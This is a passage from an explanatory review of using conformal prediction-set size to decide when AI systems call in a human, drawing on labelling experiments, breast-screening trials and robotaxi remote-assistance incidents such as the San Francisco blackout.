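The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people. People with prediction sets were more accurate than those with fixed lists on all three tasks, and more accurate than those with no help. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Sets made people significantly faster only on the names task. On the emotions task, people without help were fastest on average, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

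The model alone was still more accurate than people using prediction sets on two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, its top label was right for 67.2% of comments, about eight percentage points more than for people using sets, so handing every comment to a person would have added errors. In the object task, even people without help beat the model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a reviewer has less room to improve on a stronger model.

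### Cases that are hard for both

A reviewer's average accuracy poorly predicts their accuracy on escalated cases. In the trial, people who saw no predictions were slower and less accurate on the cases for which the model produced larger sets. If 70% of cases have singleton sets, a reviewer who is right on 90% of all cases and 95% of the singleton cases is right on only about 78% of the rest. Escalation would still help if the model's top label were right on fewer than 78% of those remaining cases. The trial's overall comparison between people and the model doesn't show whether this is true, because it mixes easy and hard cases.

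The benefit of seeing a set was also largest when the set held a single label. Under the singleton rule, a reviewer never sees those sets, so part of the measured benefit would disappear. A follow-up test on the emotions task supports this. Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 new people sets with an average of 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The two groups were about equally accurate at any given set size, so the second group did worse because it saw fewer singletons.

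The benefit also varied by category. On objects the model classified poorly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets, people tended to be less accurate with its suggestions than without them. A medical model that is weak on one group of patients could likewise make the reviewing doctor less accurate on that group. Prediction sets may also help less for groups whose sets are larger, which fits the earlier randomized trials in which results still differed between groups despite equal coverage.

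### Corrupted images and long lists

In a larger experiment, prediction sets did worse on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each from about 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a RAPS set with a coverage target of 95%. Four of each person's photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had severe artificial blur, snow or frost.

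On the ordinary photographs, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than people with the other displays, and less accurate than those with a list of ten. On the corrupted photographs, the sets had an advantage of only four percentage points, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

The two experiments gave people different alternatives to the sets. Cresswell and colleagues used fixed lists without probabilities, so only the people with sets could tell when the model was uncertain. Zhang and colleagues showed a probability next to each label on their lists, which gives the same information in more detail if the probabilities are accurate, but on corrupted photographs they often weren't. With 1,000 possible labels, the sets could also become very long. For ordinary photographs, at least 44% of the sets had more than one label, and about 7% had more than 45.

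Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether set size mattered on the corrupted photographs. In their abstract, they report an advantage especially for small sets, but in their introduction they report one at every size. If the abstract is right, prediction sets help reviewers least on the cases that a size trigger is most likely to send them. Participants offered to pay about the same for each kind of prediction, so their sense of what was useful didn't match the differences in accuracy.

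### Misleading sets and deferral messages

People can also value sets that don't make them more accurate. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, showed 18 small photographs to two groups of 15 people. One group saw the top label and the other saw a RAPS set. Both were right 76% of the time, but on a scale from 1 to 10, average trust in the model was 8.0 with sets and 5.9 with single labels. The researchers had picked photographs whose sets contained the right answer, including some where the top label was wrong, which gave the sets an advantage. Groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy from the sets.

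In their second experiment, which is closer to escalation, Babbar and colleagues trained a classifier to defer some cases to a person and build prediction sets for the rest. Deferral depends on the classifier's uncertainty and the person's likely accuracy, not on set size. They point out that deferring the cases with the largest sets doesn't ensure that a person can solve them. Removing the deferred cases before calibration also makes the remaining sets smaller. With 20% of cases deferred, the average RAPS set shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

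They compared this system with ordinary sets on 15 photographs, with 60 people in two groups. For 12 photographs, both groups saw a set that contained the right label, but the deferring system's set was smaller. For the other three, the ordinary set contained only wrong labels, while the deferring system told people it was very unsure and was leaving the decision to them to avoid misleading them.

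| Measure | Ordinary sets | Smaller sets and deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 15 photographs | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the 12 with sets in both groups | 81% | 88% |
| Implied accuracy on the 3 deferred | about 10% | about 30% |

The last row is calculated from the other two and is only approximate. On the three photographs with misleading sets, people gave one of the wrong labels from the set 93% of the time. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who got the deferral message instead did better but still got most of these photographs wrong. Escalation can remove a harmful suggestion, but the case may still be hard. The researchers chose the photographs to make these contrasts visible, so we can't use the percentages to predict error rates in a clinic.

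The experiment also can't separate the effect of the message from that of removing the misleading set. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife-camera photographs. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. A reviewer may therefore do better with just a notice that the AI has deferred than with a list that is likely to omit the correct answer, as with a novel image.

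Experience gives only partial protection from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. The suggestions were single grades, so the effect may differ in size for prediction sets. The experiments with sets described here recruited members of the public, so comparable trials with doctors are still needed.

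### Restricting the reviewer to the set

A system can also require the reviewer to pick one of the labels in the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared this strict version with a lenient one that let people choose any label. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs in 16 categories. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

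The strict version is almost the same as the singleton rule. If the set has one label, the person can only confirm it, so the classifier in effect decides alone. If the set has several labels, the person chooses among them, and if it is empty, the person may choose from all 16 categories. This makes the experiment one of the closest tests of set size as a trigger for human intervention, although a person still had to confirm each single label.

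People were more accurate under the strict version at every useful value of α. This makes sense because with α at 5%, the right label is outside the set in about 5% of cases, so someone who chooses a label outside the set in 10% of cases is wrong to do so at least half the time. The lenient version works better only if people can recognize the few sets that omit the right label, and Babbar and colleagues' results suggest that they often can't.

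Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez choose the α that makes people most accurate, instead of fixing the coverage in advance. A small α gives long lists, on which people make more mistakes, while a large α more often removes the right answer. With 120 calibration images there are only 120 thresholds to compare, but trying each one on many people would take a long time, so they use a method that lets them get information about many thresholds from one answer.

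1. Show a person the set produced by the middle threshold among those still to be compared.
2. If the answer is right, assume that it would also have been right with any smaller set that still contains the true label.
3. If the answer is wrong although the true label was in the set, assume that it would also have been wrong with any larger set.
4. Count every threshold whose set omits the true label as a failure, and repeat with the thresholds that remain.

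Each answer settles the result for about half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers cover all 120. The assumption in steps 2 and 3 can't be checked directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. On average, people were indeed more accurate with smaller sets that contained the correct label, except on very easy photographs.

The restriction can cause harm even if average accuracy rises. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines cases where people would have been right alone but are wrong because of the system. If people are right on 76% of cases and the sets omit the correct answer in 5%, independently of whether the person would have been right, the restriction turns 3.8% of all cases from right to wrong. The paper describes a way to keep this harm below a chosen limit, and finds that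 a lower limit can reduce overall accuracy. The restriction also raises a practical objection in medicine, because a doctor who is responsible for the diagnosis would need a way to record one that the system had left out.

### Several reasonable ways to read the same set

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* argues that the best use of a prediction set is, in general, underdefined, because the set contains labels but no measure of how credible each one is. A doctor who has an accurate probability for every label and knows how harmful each mistake would be can calculate the best action. Given only the set {glioma, meningioma}, the doctor first has to decide how to divide the probability between the two.

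Suppose a doctor initially gives pituitary tumour a probability of 1/2, glioma 1/3 and meningioma 1/6, and then sees this set with a stated coverage of 95%. People in the experiments described several strategies, which the paper turns into formulas.

| Use of the set | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one's own judgement against the set | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| Treat all labels in the set as equally likely | 50% | 50% | 0% |
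| Prepare for the worst case in the set | not used | not used | ignored |

The first strategy is to assign 95% of the probability to the labels in the set, divided in proportion to the doctor's earlier beliefs. A doctor who orders a certain test whenever meningioma has a probability of at least 40% would order it under the second strategy but not the first. The third strategy is to choose the action whose worst outcome across the two labels is least bad, as in the rule of Kiyani and colleagues.

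Ideally, a doctor would know from past cases how often each diagnosis was correct when the set was {glioma, meningioma}, for example 80% and 20%, and could use those frequencies instead of the stated coverage. A doctor who knew exactly how likely each diagnosis was for a given scan would gain nothing from the set. Sets can therefore help only people whose knowledge is incomplete, and how much they help depends on what is missing.

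Reviewers may also know things that the model doesn't, such as how a patient's symptoms developed, and coverage doesn't account for that knowledge. Coverage is also an average over all cases, while a reviewer sees only the escalated ones. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the screen gave the overall coverage as the probability that the particular set shown contained the answer. People chose a label from the set at almost exactly the stated rate, for example 92% of the time on the emotions task. If coverage were much lower among escalated cases, the same message would lead reviewers to trust the sets too much.

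Accuracy, like overall coverage, is an incomplete measure of success because it doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. A reviewer who thinks a condition is probably benign but orders a test because melanoma remains possible may have made the right decision even if the diagnosis is wrong. The experiments above scored labels, so they can't show whether people used the sets to avoid the most harmful mistakes.

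### Sets that people and models build together

A more recent method by Noorani and colleagues starts with a person's own list of possible labels. The model then removes labels it scores as very unlikely and adds ones the person may have overlooked. The method uses two cutoffs, a low one for labels the person listed and a high one for all others.

In the worked example, the scan has probabilities of 0.48 for glioma, 0.41 for meningioma, 0.08 for pituitary tumour and 0.03 for no tumour. A doctor proposes {glioma, no tumour}. If the doctor's labels need a probability of at least 0.05 to stay and other labels need at least 0.40 to be added, the model drops "no tumour" and adds meningioma. Noorani and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, using two cutoffs of this kind gives the smallest sets on average that rarely lose a right answer the person had and recover a chosen share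 of those the person missed.

Calibration works as before, but is done separately for two groups of past cases. Cases in which the person's list contained the correct answer determine the first cutoff, and cases in which the list omitted it determine the second. The guarantees hold if future cases and lists are exchangeable with the past ones. People may change how they make lists once they get used to the model, so another version adjusts the cutoffs after each case.

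| Test | Person's list: coverage and size | Joint set: coverage and size | Size for the model alone at similar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy photographs | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 1.65 |
| Less noisy photographs | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 2.27 |
| Patient records, GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 4.64 |
| Patient records, GPT-5 | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 1.76 |

On the very noisy photographs, the joint sets kept about 95% of the right answers that people had listed and recovered about 70% of those that people had missed. (The results table labels the 70% as the permitted failure rate, but the coverage figures are consistent only if it is the recovery rate.) Using the person's list made the sets smaller in every row of the table. The list helped GPT-5 much less than the weaker GPT-4o, so a person's first guess may become less useful as models improve.

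No one worked with the system in these tests. The lists for the photographs came from labels people had given earlier, and those for the synthetic patient records from a rule-based diagnostic program. The method also doesn't reduce the number of reviews, because a person reviews every case first. It suits cases that a trigger has already escalated, or a clinic where a doctor sees every patient anyway.

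*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 50 people counted shapes in cluttered pictures, for 1,000 trials in total. Each person saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. An AI model, given a noisier version of the picture, then produced a prediction set. The person saw the picture again for half a second, revised the range, received a second prediction set and gave a final answer.

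The results depended strongly on whether the AI's set contained the correct number. In one version of the system, people whose own range had included the correct number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 35.3% when the set omitted it. In another version, people whose range had missed the correct number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 6.4% when it didn't. Difficult pictures may explain part of these gaps, since they can mislead both the AI and the person. The researchers got better evidence by randomly assigning people to versions with different error limits. People gave up correct answers more often when the system was allowed to omit them more often.

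After each trial, the system adjusted its cutoffs much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts α. Noorani and colleagues prove that the long-run error rates stay close to their limits no matter how people behave. The limits apply to the AI's sets, not to the final answers, so a hospital using the method would still have to measure how often its doctors were right.

### Takeover time and the distance a car covers

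When the person called in is a driver, takeover time also matters. This is the time from the system's request to the driver's first response. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they held a phone or another device, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

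The spread in takeover times matters more than the average, because a system timed for the average driver gives many others too little time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people took to resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from about 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres every second. If the driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the hardest that Li and colleagues' cruise control could brake, the car travels another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres before stopping. The last column uses the camera from the earlier example, in whose image a pedestrian 17 metres away is 100 pixels tall.

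| Takeover time | Distance before the driver responds | Distance including braking | Height of a pedestrian at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | 57 m | 132 m | 13 pixels |
| 2.7 seconds | 81 m | 156 m | 11 pixels |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 375 m | 5 pixels |
| 25.7 seconds | 771 m | 846 m | 2 pixels |

To leave an average driver enough room to stop, a trigger based on set size must fire when the pedestrian is only 11 pixels tall. At that size, many harmless objects are also hard to classify. If the system waits until the image is clear enough to produce small sets, an object that still has several possible labels may already be too close for the driver to stop in time. Confidence thresholds and entropy have the same problem because they depend on the same image.

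In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds of warning before an obstacle. With less warning, drivers reacted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. The operator in the Tempe crash had 1.2 seconds, less than half the mean takeover time in the 129 studies.

The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it alerts the driver. Suppose the driver takes five seconds to respond. At a constant 108 km/h, the car covers 150 metres in that time and another 75 while braking hard, for a total of 225. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared during those five seconds, it covers 125 metres and slows to 72 km/h. Hard braking then takes another 33 metres, for a total of 158. However, a needless alarm then also forces the cars behind to react to the slowing.

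### False alarms and attention

An early trigger that fires on small, blurred objects will produce many false alarms. Suppose a driver needs to intervene once in 1,000 hours, and the system always detects this but also raises one false alarm an hour. Only one in 1,001 alarms would then be real. People respond more slowly and less often to an alarm that is usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. One false alarm an hour is already low for a set-size rule, which produced about seven alarms a minute in the earlier calculation.

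Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but a driver who almost never has to act may stop watching the road, as the operator in Tempe did. When a takeover is needed, that driver has to look up, understand the scene and choose a response before touching the controls. Remote operators also have to understand the scene, and their video may arrive late.

A prediction set could instead support a driver who is already in control. *AR-CP* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2024) combines conformal prediction with augmented reality to show drivers what an object might be when visibility is poor. The driver never gives up control, so there is no takeover delay. For the same reason, the study can't show whether a driver who has been doing something else would respond in time to an alarm triggered by set size. A driver also has far less time to read a list than the people in the labelling experiments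 had.

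## Screening programmes and self-driving fleets in use

No medical product, screening programme or driverless fleet is publicly known to use prediction-set size to decide when to call in a person. The 2024 post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* discusses a *Nature Medicine* commentary arguing that medical AI should use its uncertainty about a patient to decide when to abstain and bring in an expert. The post objects that some enthusiasts mistake overall coverage for a guarantee about each patient.

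The systems with public results send cases to a person based on signals other than set size, such as a cancer score or a traffic situation that the car's software can't resolve. Some companies may use set size without disclosing it, since few publish their exact rule for requesting human help. Experience with these systems is still relevant to set size, because overloaded reviewers, wrong answers and unanswered requests cause problems whatever the trigger.

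### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. In PRAIM, a study at 12 German sites, 119 radiologists could choose whether to read with an AI system from Vara, the company behind the retrospective simulation by Leibig and colleagues. They screened 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support.

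Vara describes the system as a combination of normal triage and a safety net. The AI marks exams it classifies as clearly normal. If a radiologist clears an exam that the AI rates as highly suspicious, the safety net asks for another look. The remaining exams get no mark. In terms of prediction sets, the radiologist sees the AI's output when the set would be {no cancer} or {cancer}, and nothing when it would contain both labels. The singleton rule does the opposite and involves a person only when the AI's prediction is uncertain.

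According to Lund University, which ran the randomized MASAI trial in Sweden, AI scored each mammogram for risk on a ten-point scale and marked suspicious findings in the image. Two radiologists read the exams with the top score, and one radiologist read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

The rates below are per 1,000 women. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round.

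| Study and group | Women | Cancers found | Recalls | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, with AI | 260,739 | 6.7 | 37.4 | left to follow-up |
| PRAIM, without AI | 202,355 | 5.7 | 38.3 | left to follow-up |
| MASAI, with AI | about 53,000 | 6.4 | 21 | 1.55 |
| MASAI, without AI | about 53,000 | 5.0 | 19 | 1.76 |

In PRAIM, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates in Consultant360 imply that radiologists recalled 5.6 women for every cancer found with AI and 6.7 without it. But the study did not assign exams at random, which CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* names as a source of bias. If radiologists tended to use the AI for suspicious exams, the AI group would contain more cancers for that reason alone. The researchers conclude that AI can reduce workload,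 but radiologists still read all the exams, so PRAIM can't show what would happen if nobody read the ones marked normal.

MASAI is stronger evidence because it assigned women to groups at random. It also measured interval cancers, many of which are tumours that screening missed. A higher detection rate doesn't show how many of these there are, and it is less valuable if the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

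*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomized 105,934 women. The trial's main finding was that AI-supported screening did not lead to more interval cancers than double reading. The rates that HealthDay (2026) gives correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The press release on ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the women with AI-supported screening were no worse off.

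Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds, is

cancers found / (cancers found + interval cancers).

Sensitivity with AI was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%, against 73.8% in the control group. Chance is a less likely explanation for this difference (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so screening with AI found more cancers without a noticeably higher share of false alarms.

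The number of readings fell by 44%, from two per exam under double reading to about 1.1, so most exams had a single reader. Radiologists' time may have fallen by less, because the exams with two readers were the suspicious ones.

The MASAI trial provides limited evidence about set size, partly because its score measures how likely cancer is, while set size measures how uncertain the AI's prediction is. An exam with a cancer probability of 0.97 could have the one-label set {cancer}, which the singleton rule would leave to the AI, but in MASAI it would go to two radiologists. Every exam also had at least one human reader, who saw the AI's marks. The trial compared the routing and marks together against double reading, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

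A screening programme could still use the design by sending exams with the prediction set {no cancer} to one radiologist and all others to two. If that set were wrong, the patient would miss a second reading, but one radiologist would still read her exam. This would be a much safer first trial of set size than letting the AI clear women by itself.

### Products that decide without a doctor

A few products make decisions alone. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it retrospectively on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals, of which 1,100 were abnormal and 429 were normal.

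The product correctly cleared 120 of the normal X-rays but also cleared 10 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but 10 of its 130 automatic reports (7.7%) were wrong. Sensitivity is calculated over all abnormal X-rays, whereas the 7.7% is calculated over only the automatic reports. Coverage and singleton error differ for the same reason.

The share of automatic reports that are wrong depends on how many patients have an abnormality. Suppose only 20% do, and the product performs equally well within each group. Among 1,000 patients, it would clear 224 of the 800 normal X-rays and about two of the 200 abnormal ones. It would therefore automate 23% of reports instead of 8.5%, and about 0.8% of those automatic reports would be wrong. A hospital with sicker patients would have fewer of its reports automated, and a larger share of them would be wrong.

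ChestLink reports X-rays on its own only when it classifies them as normal, and a radiologist reports the rest. This resembles the rule of releasing patients only when their prediction set contains only the negative label. Uncertain X-rays and those showing obvious disease both go to a radiologist, which makes sense because both groups of patients need a doctor.

In England, DERM can discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer before a dermatologist sees them. NICE, the body that advises the country's health service on treatments, approved it in 2025 for three years of use while hospitals collect more evidence. One open question was how well DERM works on black and brown skin, and earlier tests of prediction sets had little data on those skin tones.

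### When a driverless car asks for help

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so their software sends questions to office staff who see the car's camera images. Companies call this remote assistance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how it works, and they described similar arrangements with a few important differences.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote that a car contacts remote staff when more context may help in an ambiguous situation, even if the car could confidently proceed. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to which path leads around an obstacle. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example. At May Mobility, staff may suggest or approve driving choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. None of the companies mentions prediction sets in its reply, and a list of situations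 or a confidence threshold could produce the same requests.

In almost every case the car makes the final decision. Staff at Aurora, May Mobility, Waymo and Zoox give advice, and the software can reject advice that seems unsafe. Tesla is an exception because its staff can, as a last resort, steer a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

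Waymo also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers. A set-size trigger could work the same way, with the car sending a request when an object's set holds two labels and withdrawing it if the next frames leave only one. Staff would then see only the cases that stay ambiguous. The earlier calculation of about seven alarms a minute counted every brief ambiguity, so this could reduce the number considerably, provided that the car can slow down or wait in the meantime.

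*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request human help. Waymo argues that people can learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests, because so many resolve on their own. That may be true, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that changed the car's plan, which Markey had asked for. Without that share, outsiders can't work out how many errors the human check prevents.

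Staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often cars send questions to remote staff. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, which each week drive over four million miles and provide 400,000 rides. That is about 340 miles and 34 rides per staff-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and staff were never idle, they could handle one question every three miles. The true rate is surely lower, since staffing plans allow for idle time, but the public figures are compatible with one question per ride or one every fifty rides.

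Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, all covered by a recall in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With 70 people on duty, each would now support 64 cars instead of 43. Their workload may not have risen in proportion, because Waymo expects software improvements to reduce requests per mile.

Markey's report raises concerns about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the office. Waymo says the typical one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 milliseconds for its staff in the Philippines. This difference matters little when a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. It would matter much more if staff had to prevent collisions, but the companies rely on the car to do that.

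### A wrong answer from a remote agent

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without anyone being hurt.

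The trigger worked in this case. The car detected its uncertainty, stopped and sent a clear question with two possible answers, much like a two-label prediction set, but the person gave the wrong answer. A retrospective test that assumes a perfect reviewer would have counted this request as an error avoided, even though the outcome would have been better if the car had kept to its initial decision and stayed where it was.

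The car's ability to reject unsafe advice didn't help either, and Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances about this safeguard. A car can reject advice to drive into a cyclist it has detected. But if it requests help because it can't determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little evidence with which to overrule the reply. A size trigger would request help in uncertain cases like this, where advice is hardest to check.

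Set size alone doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake could do, so a simple change would be to require stronger confirmation when one of the possible answers is dangerous. The car could ask a second person before passing a possible school bus, or wait until the bus leaves. Waiting takes a minute or so, while passing wrongly could kill a child.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" and a backlog.

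According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Their requests began to greatly exceed normal volumes at about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and started to park its cars or call them back.

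The filing reports 1,593 stops, almost two per car, in which a car could not proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some later accounts gave the number of stops as the number of cars. For example, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

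The count of stops can include traffic jams and cars waiting behind other stationary vehicles, so not every stop was due to a dark signal. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The cars handled most intersections without a long delay, but the delays at the others were enough to obstruct the city.

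*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents with driverless cars reported in city records between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and stationary Waymo cars held up public transport seven times. The agency believes the records undercount the incidents because emergency staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

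The company's telephone line for emergency services became a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. When a car stops in front of a fire engine, someone has to reach the company quickly, but an event that stops many cars also produces many calls.

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble started. Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. According to the city, a Waymo was already blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the hotline at around 3 p.m. These early stops may have had other causes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides doesn't clear the streets at once, because cars on their way to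 a depot still have to cross dark intersections.

In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction matters for prediction sets because each car's caution was reasonable by itself, but the company wrongly relied on quick human answers in a situation where hundreds of cars would send the same question.

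### Queues when many cars ask at once

An average escalation rate hides such days. If a fleet escalates 1% of intersections to a human on 364 days and 50% on one day, its yearly average is only 1.1%, assuming equal traffic every day. A company that staffs for the average will have far too few people on the day of the outage. Coverage also doesn't show whether large sets arrive one at a time or all together.

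Take a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars with ten remote agents, who need half a minute per request. A waiting car can't send another request. When the agents are overloaded, the time from a car's request to its answer is therefore

(cars × minutes per request / agents) − minutes of driving between requests.

On a normal day, each car sends a request after an hour of driving, and the formula gives a negative number, which means the agents can keep up. If requests arrive at random, a car waits less than two seconds for an agent to become free. In a blackout, each car might send a request after ten minutes of driving.

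| Situation | Driving between requests | Agents | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 60 minutes | 10 | about half a minute |
| Blackout | 10 minutes | 10 | 30 minutes |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 10 minutes | 20 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout, fewer questions | 60 minutes | 10 | about half a minute |

When requests increase sixfold, the wait for an answer grows by a factor of about 60. In the second row, each car spends three quarters of its time standing still. Doubling the staff still leaves a ten-minute wait, which is far too long for a car stopped in an intersection. The fleet would need about 40 agents to keep up, and 30 of them would be idle on a normal day.

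Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the reason for the dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

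Sharing information about the outage is a better remedy than loosening the threshold for requesting human help. When a car sees a single dark traffic light, its prediction set could include a broken bulb, a blocked view and a power cut. Telling the whole fleet about a citywide blackout removes most of this doubt, but the cars then cross more intersections without a human check. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how often those checks corrected them, a figure Waymo withholds.

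The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may release a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front still waits. They can avoid this by treating the cars as one system and first freeing those that block the most traffic or stand in the way of an ambulance. Set size can't determine this order because it measures uncertainty in the car's predictions, not the car's position. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a system for ranking operational problems by urgency.

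### What the car does if nobody answers

A hospital can leave most uncertain scans in a queue overnight, but a car stopped in an intersection causes harm while it waits. Requesting human help is therefore safe only if the car also has a fallback for when no one responds.

The operators describe such plans in their replies to Markey. Aurora requires that a missing answer not affect the truck's safety, and its trucks would respond with a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if they have too much to do. This limits the queue in advance, but it works better for a gradual rise in requests than for a sudden one, when the cars are already on the road.

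Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. During the outage, however, the cars were still connected, but their requests were in a queue. By Waymo's account, they were designed to wait until someone dealt with the request, so some waited in the intersection. A time limit would cover both lost contact and delayed answers. After 20 seconds without an answer, for example, the car could treat the request as failed and either cross when the way is clear or pull over before the intersection.

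Waymo's business decisions also lengthened the queue. At the hearing, its incident manager said the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after requests surged. A limit set in advance, such as "accept no new rides once the average answer takes over a minute", would have stopped new rides sooner.

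Correlated trouble occurred again in November 2026, when Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Being able to recognize a blackout doesn't help a vehicle in a flood. Developers can remove the uncertainty about any situation they have already encountered, so the next surge will probably come from a new one.

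### Shared mistakes

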